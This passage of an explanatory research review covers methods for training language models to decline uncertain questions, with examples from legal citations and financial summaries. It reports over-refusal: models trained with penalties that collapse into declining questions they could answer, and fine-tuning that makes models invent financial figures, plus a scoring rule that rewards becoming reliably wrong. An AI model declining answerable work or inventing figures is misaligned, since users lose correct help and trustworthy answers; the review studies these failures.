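The researchers set τ to 0.5. This is the maximum share of the target probability that can move from the correct word to the reject symbol. Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 10% and its top-ranked word 40%. The share moved is 0.5 × (1 − 0.10/0.40), or 37.5%, so the training target is 62.5% on the correct word and 37.5% on the reject symbol. If the correct word is already ranked top, no probability moves. A second term penalizes the model for rejecting when it was right.

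In normal use the model never prints the symbol. Seal compares eight candidate continuations as the model writes and lowers the scores of those where the symbol had a high probability. This steers the model towards facts it is more confident about, but does not by itself make it decline. In an extension, Huang and colleagues let the model produce the symbol. When it did, they discarded the draft and had the model write a refusal. This version beat R-Tuning at both answering known questions and declining unknown ones.

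Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B on 10,000 short questions and 2,000 long ones drawn from Wikipedia, and tested them on six sets of factual questions. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, by a relative 8.59% on short answers and 10.80% on long ones. On SimpleQA, for example, Llama 3 8B went from 8.71% right to 9.48%.

However, the original models, before any fine-tuning, scored higher than the Seal versions in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and test. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, the share of supported claims was 33.1% before fine-tuning, 25.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8% with Seal. Seal repairs some of the damage from fine-tuning, which is useful to a developer who has to fine-tune anyway.

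### When fine-tuning on financial text causes fabrication

A bank might fine-tune a model on company reports so that it writes like an analyst. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether this kind of training affects a model's tendency to invent figures. They trained one version of Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and a second on 3,500 examples that also included financial questions and calculations. Both versions and the original model then summarized 240 short texts, 80 of them from real annual reports. Half the texts contained no absolute figures.

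Li and Liu sorted fabrications by how hard they are to detect:

| Kind of fabrication | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Claims without a number, such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

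(The abstract gives 98% for the third model's currency amounts, but the results tables give 90.8%.)

Li and Liu conclude that fine-tuning increased fabrication at all three levels. The first two rows strongly support this. In the third row, the original model has the highest rate, which they attribute to their detector flagging phrases such as "remained stable" even when the model had copied them correctly from the source. A manual check of a sample put the original model's true rate near zero. If they are right, the conclusion also holds for the third row, but the evidence for it there is the manual check, not the measured rates.

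The invented figures were mostly stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second's. One source text included 142% growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The first tuned model produced revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million.

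Training on calculations made the problem worse. To test whether the larger amount of data was the cause, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its rate for currency amounts was 64.6%. That figure is probably too low, because the model often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. Still, the result is not evidence that more data alone raises the rate.

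This result comes from one small, old model with a narrow set of training examples, and a careful developer would probably not see rates near 90%. None of the training examples showed the model when to leave a figure out. A firm could take a model whose developer trained it to decline, fine-tune it on polished reports full of figures, and remove the habit without noticing. To reduce this risk, the firm could include examples of summaries that leave out figures the source lacks. It could then run Li and Liu's simplest test by asking for summaries of texts without figures and counting the amounts that appear in the summaries.

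### Can declining stay within one domain?

A developer might want a model to decline doubtful citations while still explaining the law, or to be strict about law and finance and relaxed about film trivia. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that tests how well a model limits its refusals to the intended topics, using 394 harmless concepts arranged in a tree. If a model has to refuse questions about rivers, it should also refuse questions about the Nile, a sub-concept, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

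Researchers tested instructions, fine-tuning and direct changes to the model's internal activity on up to six models each. With a plain instruction, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% of questions about the target concept and 73% of those about its sub-concepts, and answered 79% of questions about related concepts. After fine-tuning on examples, it refused 82% and 76%, and answered 70% of the related questions. Fine-tuning therefore brought the two refusal rates closer together, but the model wrongly refused more of the related questions. Its training data included questions about sub-concepts, which gave it some help. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples in its instructions, struck the best balance, refusing 80% of the sub-concept questions and answering 95% of the related ones.

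Combined concepts, such as bodies of water in England, were harder, and fine-tuned models answered only 48% of the related questions on average. "Citations in aviation law" is also a combined concept, so a model fine-tuned to refuse requests for them might also stop explaining aviation law or citing cases in other fields. This is an inference, because Vasisht and colleagues tested refusals of whole topics that the models knew a lot about, and refusals for lack of knowledge may spread differently to related questions.

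Li and Gu provide some evidence that training a model to decline in one subject makes it decline more in many others. They trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem, which asked for the price of a phone call but left out the opening rate. A frozen copy of the model was given an instruction to decline, and the other copy, which was not given the instruction, was trained to write what the frozen copy would have written. After ten updates, Qwen3-8B declined 85.9% of unanswerable questions with no instruction, up from 47.8%. It also declined more often in history and in graduate-level science, where the share of questions it declined nearly tripled. When they repeated the training on Qwen3-4B with the opening rate restored, the model declined no more than before, so the effect depended on the missing fact. A developer who trains a model to notice missing information in company accounts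 should therefore expect it to decline more in other subjects too.

Training to decline may carry over less well between kinds of error than between subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on what the model associates with a person or thing from wrong answers that don't. Giving the city where someone worked as their birthplace would be an error of association. After training on 1,000 unconnected errors, a Llama model declined 82% of new questions that had led to unconnected errors, but only 28% of those that had led to errors of association. Training on errors of association also generalized poorly. A false case about a real airline may well be an error of association, so a developer who trains only on obscure or made-up names could fail to prevent the fabrications a lawyer is most likely to believe.

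## Rewarding a model for declining

Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on fixed labels that can become outdated. For each question, the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To teach the model to decline when unsure, a developer can score declining above a wrong answer and below a right one. This method has produced the best trade-offs between errors and coverage so far, but it can teach a model to decline nearly everything.

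### Three outcomes instead of two

Developers usually train reasoning models with two scores, one for a right answer and a lower one for anything else. "I don't know" then gets the same score as an invented case, so a model loses nothing by guessing. During training, a three-outcome reward applies the scoring scheme from the section on the rule: one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus λ for a wrong answer.

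The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to each question with one another. The training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes two replies to a request for a precedent, one that declines and one that invents a case. With a two-outcome reward, both replies earn −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a three-outcome reward and λ = 1, declining earns 0 and inventing a case earns −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so declining gets an advantage of +1 and inventing a case gets −1. If the group instead contains two right answers and one reply that declines, declining scores below the average and becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore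 make declining more or less likely, depending on the other replies in the group.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with λ = 1. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are Llama's closed-book averages over the four sets, with the last two columns calculated from the other figures:

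| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62.3% |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 62.7% |
| Two-outcome reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Three-outcome reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 39.8% |

Fine-tuning and the three-outcome reward made the model decline about equally often, but only the reward made it better at choosing when to decline. The three-outcome reward removed 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost one right answer. The two-outcome reward produced the most right answers but eliminated declining, which is direct evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can stop a model from declining.

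With retrieved documents, the three-outcome reward cut the model's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-outcome reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%). On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the three-outcome model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the two-outcome model was wrong nearly every time.

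Wei and colleagues also tested whether the graded answers need to be fresh. Training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers left wrong answers on CRAG at 43.7%, no better than before training. Adding fixed labels for questions the model originally couldn't answer made results with the three-outcome reward slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date.

They tried other rewards for declining as well, keeping right answers at +1 and wrong ones at −1:

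| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The recommended reward for declining is zero because it gives the highest score when a wrong answer cancels one right answer. The ranking changes for a court filing, where a wrong answer does more harm. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removes 3.6 wrong answers and loses 6.1 right ones, so it is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

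*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps λ = 1, so the threshold stays at 0.5. It measures how often the model's attempts at a question succeed during training and adjusts the advantage of declining to match. Declining gains 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and loses 0.67 if five are. The adjustment changes sign at a 50% success rate, so it strengthens the incentive to decline below the threshold and to answer above it, without moving the threshold. The gains were small. In a single training run, the variant chose better when to decline on 17 of 31 test sets, with accuracy almost unchanged. Raising the threshold to 0.9, as a lawyer might need, still requires a higher penalty.

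### Raising the penalty

An easier method is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide when to decline. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on 11 frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, using questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The instructions allowed declining and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At every penalty level, the models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about nine points per question on average, while a model that declines everything loses none.

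At least in models from 2025, instructions seem to work much better for stopping a model from declining, as they did with GPT-5-mini, than for getting it to decline more often when the stakes are higher. Newer models may respond better.

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each speaker either always lies or always tells the truth, using a different penalty for each copy. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got 3% or less wrong and declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined to answer any of them.

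They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. (The table assumes that every answer was right, wrong or declined.)

| Error penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

A penalty of 1 removes nearly half the errors and loses only one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven right answers for each error removed. That is worthwhile if a false citation does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does only five times as much.

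A single model that adapts to the stakes would be more convenient than one model per penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty between questions and stating it in the prompt. Its rate of declining changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models, which weakens the case for the proposal to tell models the stakes.

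They also found that asking again can undo the model's caution. When they repeated each puzzle until the λ = 1 model gave an answer, up to 64 times, the share it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and the share it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers roughly doubled, to about 7%. They present repetition as a useful way to get more answers, which it is for puzzles. But a user who keeps asking a chatbot for a precedent is unknowingly doing the same thing.

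Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for declining instead of the penalty. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. A reward of r for declining has the same effect as an error penalty of (1 + r)/(1 − r). They trained Granite 3.3 2B, from IBM, and Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for declining | Equivalent λ | Granite: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined |
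|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing within a narrow range of rewards, while Qwen changed gradually. Even for Qwen, the benefit was uneven. Before training, when given the option to decline, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training with a reward of zero for declining, it got about the same share wrong, but its share of right answers was ten points lower. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's jump to declining 100% of questions is far too large to be chance.

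Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Before training, Granite declined 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so almost no replies during training declined, and the trained model never did. To address this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for declining, the model declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% before any training to 26%, and its right answers fell from about 50% to 35%.

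### How a model can stop answering altogether

Che and colleagues explain how a penalty can make a model decline questions it could answer. They prove this for a simplified model and test the prediction on real ones.

The trouble begins when answering every question loses points on average. Suppose λ = 4.5 and the training set has four hard questions for every easy one. If the model is right 25% of the time on hard questions, answering one is worth 0.25 − 4.5 × 0.75, or about −3.1 points. If it is right 95% of the time on easy questions, answering one is worth about +0.7. Answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question on average. Ideally, the model would decline the hard questions and keep answering the easy ones.

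However, training adjusts the model in small steps, and many of the same internal mechanisms determine whether the model answers each question. Training on each hard question lowers a shared tendency to answer, so the model also becomes less likely to answer easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that this effect on easy questions depends on the shared mechanisms. If every question had its own separate setting, the model would settle close to the correct threshold for each.

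Developers normally add an anchor to the training, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and might expect it to stop the slide. The usual anchor is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p is the probability of answering, the anchor's pull back towards the start is proportional to

p(1 − p) × distance from the start

with the distance measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The push from the reward contains the same factor p(1 − p). A model that started out answering 88% of the time and now answers 50% feels a pull of about 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. When it answers only one question in a thousand, it is more than four times as far from the start, but the pull has dropped to about 0.001 × 8.9, or 0.009. The anchor and the reward on easy questions fade together, just when the model needs them to recover.

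A developer could easily miss that a model has stopped answering questions. Its average reward rises from −2.4 towards zero as it declines more often, so the training chart seems to show steady improvement. The developer would notice the collapse only by also tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to answer correctly.

To test a real model, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia, with λ = 4.5 and 80% hard questions. The model had to start each reply with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

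The model could still answer the held-out questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training. They forced 256 answers to each of the 500 questions at several points in training. For at least 432 of the questions, they could show with 95% confidence that accuracy stayed above the 0.82 threshold at every point.

A control run showed that the hard questions' contribution to the reward signal caused the collapse. The control removed only that contribution and still applied the anchor to the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, on a fixed set of questions, the push from the reward was still strong in the control run but exactly zero in the collapsed model, where the anchor's pull was also almost zero.

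A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended differently. This model was more cautious from the start. When allowed to decline, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. It too collapsed within ten steps, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so it was still declining many of the easy questions. The theory predicts that a model can escape eventually, but a developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have a model that almost never answered.

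These experiments cover one model family and short trivia questions, in a mixture that the researchers designed to make answering everything a losing strategy. The forced choice of first symbol also differs from normal use, where a model can reason for a page before it declines. Nobody has tested whether the collapse happens under those conditions. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to produce answers and refusals.

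The starting condition may still be common. Che and colleagues cite a late-2025 benchmark of difficult knowledge questions that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. A developer who trained on questions like these, even with λ = 1, could start in the dangerous region, and obscure court decisions are likely to be just as hard. Granite's behaviour in the medical test also fits this mechanism. Before training, it was right on 46.8% of the questions, so answering everything would have averaged −0.06 points per question, while declining everything would have averaged 0.30. After training, it declined everything. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so answering everything would have averaged 0.35, and it kept answering. Jha and colleagues did not look for this mechanism, so the match is only suggestive.

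### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem once a model rarely answers a question. Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model writes eight replies, seven of which decline and get a reward of 0. If the eighth is wrong, its reward is −4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. If the eighth is right, its reward is 1, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is +2.65. A penalty of 100 would also give −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty, so the model is in effect training with λ = 1 whatever value the developer chose.

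Consider a citation that the model has a 70% chance of getting right. Under the intended rule, answering is worth

0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65

so the model should decline. Under the effective rule it is worth

0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = +0.40

so the training pushes the model to answer. The same reversal affects every question where the chance of being right lies between 50% and 82%, and a lawyer would get exactly the doubtful citations that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

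The effect applies only while the model answers a question less often than about once per group, which here means one time in eight. Above that rate, the intended penalty takes effect again and lowers the answering rate. The rate on these doubtful questions therefore settles at a low level that depends on the size of the group, not on how harmful an error would be.

Che and colleagues confirmed this on a small component that decided whether to answer. The component had four adjustable numbers, and the experiment used a frozen model's signals and answers graded in advance. When the model answered rarely, changing λ made no difference to the push. They did not test this in a full model. Their collapse experiment used a method without this division, so the two failures are independent. A developer can prevent λ from losing its effect by subtracting the group's average and leaving out the division.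 Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does this for their logic puzzles, which may be one reason their higher penalties had a visible effect.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL cut errors without making the model stop answering, which seems to contradict the theory. Che and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. TruthRL used λ = 1, so the division by the standard deviation had no larger penalty to cancel. Its training questions may not have met the starting condition either. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so answering gained slightly more reward than it lost.

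The closed-book results are harder to explain this way. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, so answering lost points on average. After three-outcome training, it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong and declined the remaining 66.4%, far more than before. It kept most of its right answers, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 61% to 26%. This is close to what a developer would want, unlike the collapse to near zero.

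One possible explanation is that a model that reasons before it replies can distinguish questions better than one that has to decide with its first symbol. The lower penalty also makes the pressure to decline much weaker. Raising λ to 4.5 or 9 in TruthRL's setup would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment. The closest existing test is the one on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model's rate of declining easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything and had not recovered when training ended. This looks like the pattern that Che and colleagues predict, with a much faster recovery at the lower penalty, though Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the result at a penalty of 10 as the model learning where its limits are.

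The evidence supports moderate penalties more strongly than high ones. At λ = 1, three-outcome rewards worked in several models and subjects, with Granite as the main exception. Court filings warrant penalties of 9 or far more, but results at 10 and above are mixed.

### Training the model to report its confidence

Another approach removes declining from training. The model always answers and states how confident it is, and training scores both the answer and the stated confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold for declining only when people use the model.

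This needs a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong):

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that reports 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for reporting 100% and 0.45 for reporting 50%. In general, an honest report earns p² on average when the chance of being right is p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule rewards that choice. A logarithmic score can fall without limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

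Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which resembles a legal search that misses the key case. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training with the confidence reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points.

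On six other sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics, the gap was 40 points before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased it to 46, making the model's confidence less trustworthy on subjects outside its training. In TruthRL's tests, ordinary reinforcement learning also made the model decline less often. The confidence reward reduced the gap to 21 points, but that is still too wide to enforce a threshold of 0.9 on a new subject, so a law firm would need to check calibration on legal questions specifically.

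Che and colleagues propose the same reward as the repair for collapse, with one change. They show that the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. If the score is written as one minus the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.79, while one that is right only 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence gets 0.91. On a hard question, the model can therefore raise its score by becoming reliably wrong. A separate reward for being right corrects this if it is worth more than one point. Damani and colleagues set it at one, which leaves almost no incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Che and colleagues set it at two.

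The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the mixture that had caused the collapse. Across three runs, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%, with a Brier penalty of 0.05. All three measures improved, whereas the penalty had driven coverage to almost nothing.

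The smaller model's coverage started at 47% on questions it got right more than 90% of the time, so its confidence reports were poor at first, and they were still imperfect at the end. In these runs, a small trained component read the confidence from the model's internal activity, much like a probe. The repair is therefore untested for confidence that a model states in words, although Damani and colleagues had success with stated confidence in their own tests.

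A comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues favours the penalty. They trained a version of the confidence method on competition mathematics and applied the matching threshold afterwards. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained with a penalty scored higher at every other penalty level, especially the high ones. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a penalty teaches a model when to stop searching for a solution, which a confidence score added at the end doesn't capture. Recalling a citation takes little searching, so this advantage may not carry over to citations. The confidence method also lets one model serve every threshold, whereas the penalty method needed a separate model for each.

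### What a reward for citations would need

None of these results come from training specifically on legal citations or company accounts. The models were trained on factual questions, trivia, mathematics, medical exams and logic puzzles, and most questions had one short answer that a program or another model could grade. A reward for citations also needs a program or model that can grade them.

With the three-outcome reward, the grader doesn't have to determine whether a suitable precedent exists, because declining earns zero either way. The grader only has to identify whether a reply names a case and, if so, check that case.

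The grading has to be very accurate, and marking correct answers wrong is particularly damaging. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model gave essentially no correct answers and declined about 96% of the questions. This was probably because the program marked correct answers wrong when their wording differed from the reference answer, which made declining the safest reply. Che and colleagues audited their own string-matching program and found that 5–13% of all answers to hard questions were correct but marked wrong.

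High penalties magnify the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose λ = 9 and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct citations. A model that is certain of a citation then earns one point 90% of the time and loses nine points 10% of the time, for an average of zero, so it gains nothing by answering, however sure it is. This kind of mistake is likely with legal citations because one decision can have several correct references, as *Rodriguez v. United States* does. The grader would need a database that links these references and a policy for cases missing from the database, since treating every missing case as invented would teach the model to decline to cite real trial-court orders.

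A language model used as a grader handles differences in wording better, but without a database it could accept a made-up answer that sounds plausible. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human judgements 82.3% of the time when the makers of their benchmark checked it. That level of agreement is too low to reliably enforce a threshold of 0.9.

For financial figures, the grader has to match every identifying detail, from the company to the unit, while allowing for rounding. It also has to account for restatements, because a company may revise its 2024 revenue in its 2025 report, leaving two official figures for the same year.

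Giving a model a point for each correct citation in a whole brief would reward it for padding the brief with famous cases it can cite reliably. The reward would have to count only citations that support the argument and are needed for it, so checking that each case exists would not be enough.

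## Deciding outside the model with a confidence threshold

A developer can also apply a confidence threshold without training the model to report its confidence. The model answers every question, a separate estimator scores how likely the answer is to be right, and software withholds any answer that scores below the threshold. If a user asks for a precedent and the model's answer scores too low, the software replaces it with "I don't know of one."

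As with trained confidence reports, the model can't learn to decline everything, and one model can serve both a law firm and a trivia app with different thresholds. But the method works only as well as the estimator separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Four ways to score an answer

The estimator that needs the least computation, almost none, averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a short piece of text) in its answer. But this average measures confidence in the wording as much as in the fact. If the model splits its probability between "11th Circuit" and "Eleventh Circuit", the score drops even though both mean the same court. After "v. China Southern", the next word is almost certain to be "Airlines", whether or not the case exists.

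Self-rating puts the model's answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" relative to "False". This takes one more pass through the model and relies on the same faulty knowledge that produced the answer.

A third estimator asks the same question several times and measures agreement. Its best-known form, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

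entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and the other two share a different answer, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. This suits invented citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but recalled the authors of real ones accurately. The method needs several extra answers per question, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

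The last option is a probe, which the developer trains on a few thousand of the model's answers marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe scores each answer with almost no extra compute. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most models that companies offer only as an online service.

### Answering better or withholding better

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares estimators like these with training a model to decline. If two systems built on the same model have equal coverage, one can have a lower error rate for only two reasons: it gets more questions right, or it chooses better which answers to withhold. The paper separates the two:

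error rate among answers = E/c − A − W × (1 − c)/c

Here c is coverage, and E is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. A, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it spoiled, all divided by the number of questions answered. W, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

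Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Two systems built on it each decline 40 questions, 30 of which it would have got wrong, so W is 0.75 for both. One system leaves the model unchanged, so A is 0 and the error rate is

0.40/0.60 − 0 − 0.75 × 0.40/0.60 = 0.167

or 10 wrong answers out of 60. The other also trains the model, which corrects eight of the 60 remaining answers and spoils two. A is then 6/60, or 0.10, and the error rate falls to 0.067, or 4 out of 60. The trained system seems to know its limits better, but both chose equally well what to withhold.

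The researchers found much the same pattern in TruthRL, the three-outcome reward method. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the original models would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. At the same coverage, a confidence threshold brought this share (W) to 59.5% with token probabilities, 74.8% with self-rating and 84.6% with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy therefore chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with A averaging 5.1 percentage points.

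This suggested a simple method, which the paper calls TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). The developer trains the model with the ordinary two-outcome reward, then adds an estimator and a threshold. In Wei and colleagues' tests, models trained with that reward stopped declining to answer, but that does no harm here because the software declines instead.

The researchers tested TAPS on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. All were general factual questions with short answers, and the models had no documents to consult. The comparison included R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the incentive to decline during training. These are average error rates among answers, with TAPS using a probe and matching each rival's coverage:

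| Rival method | Rival's error rate | TAPS error rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (three reward settings) | 27.45% | 25.96% | 1.49 |
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 20.86% | 8.12 |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 22.55% | 9.41 |

TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. TAPS was 5.05 points better on average with that model, but 0.30 points worse with the other two. The 27 comparisons also overlap, because each model and question set appears three times, once for each version of TruthRL.

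The case for TAPS is stronger on control over coverage than on accuracy. Raising TruthRL's reward for declining to answer from −0.5 to +0.5 changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Adjusting a threshold can produce almost any coverage without retraining. Adding an estimator to TruthRL would only lower its coverage, because the model leaves no draft to restore when it declines to answer.

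However, training for accuracy often weakened the other three estimators, especially for Llama, while a probe newly fitted to the trained model still worked well. Developers should therefore choose the estimator after training.

None of these systems was nearly accurate enough for a court filing. When TAPS answered the same share of questions as the standard version of TruthRL, it declined 44% of them on average and still got 26% of its answers wrong. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate, but only as far as the estimator can identify answers that are reliably right.

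### Confidently wrong financial figures

The best evidence from finance concerns errors that repeated sampling misses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three models on FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of S&P 500 companies. Each model had to calculate a figure, such as a growth rate or a share of a total, from an excerpt of a filing. Wang then asked for the answer eight more times and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

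Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. The last two columns below show how well two kinds of estimator ranked the confident answers. The score is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

| Model | Right answers | Confident but wrong, as a share of all answers | Probe | Best of token probabilities and self-rating |
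|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 19% | 0.766 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 5% | 0.701 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% | 14% | 0.755 | 0.624 |

The probe did best on calculation errors, in which the model had the right inputs, and on wrong signs, such as a fall reported as a rise. It had no consistent advantage on misplaced decimal points. The 0.70 for Llama is a modest result, because a probe on a model with random parameters scored 0.625 in a smaller test by picking up surface features of the text.

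Probes also transferred badly. Wang repeated the test on TAT-QA, another set of questions about annual reports. Its questions are shorter and rely more on looking up figures. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 points of its score and usually did worse than the estimators that need fewer resources. A bank would therefore have to train a probe on its own kind of question. Within TAT-QA, there were too few confident errors to establish that the probe was better.

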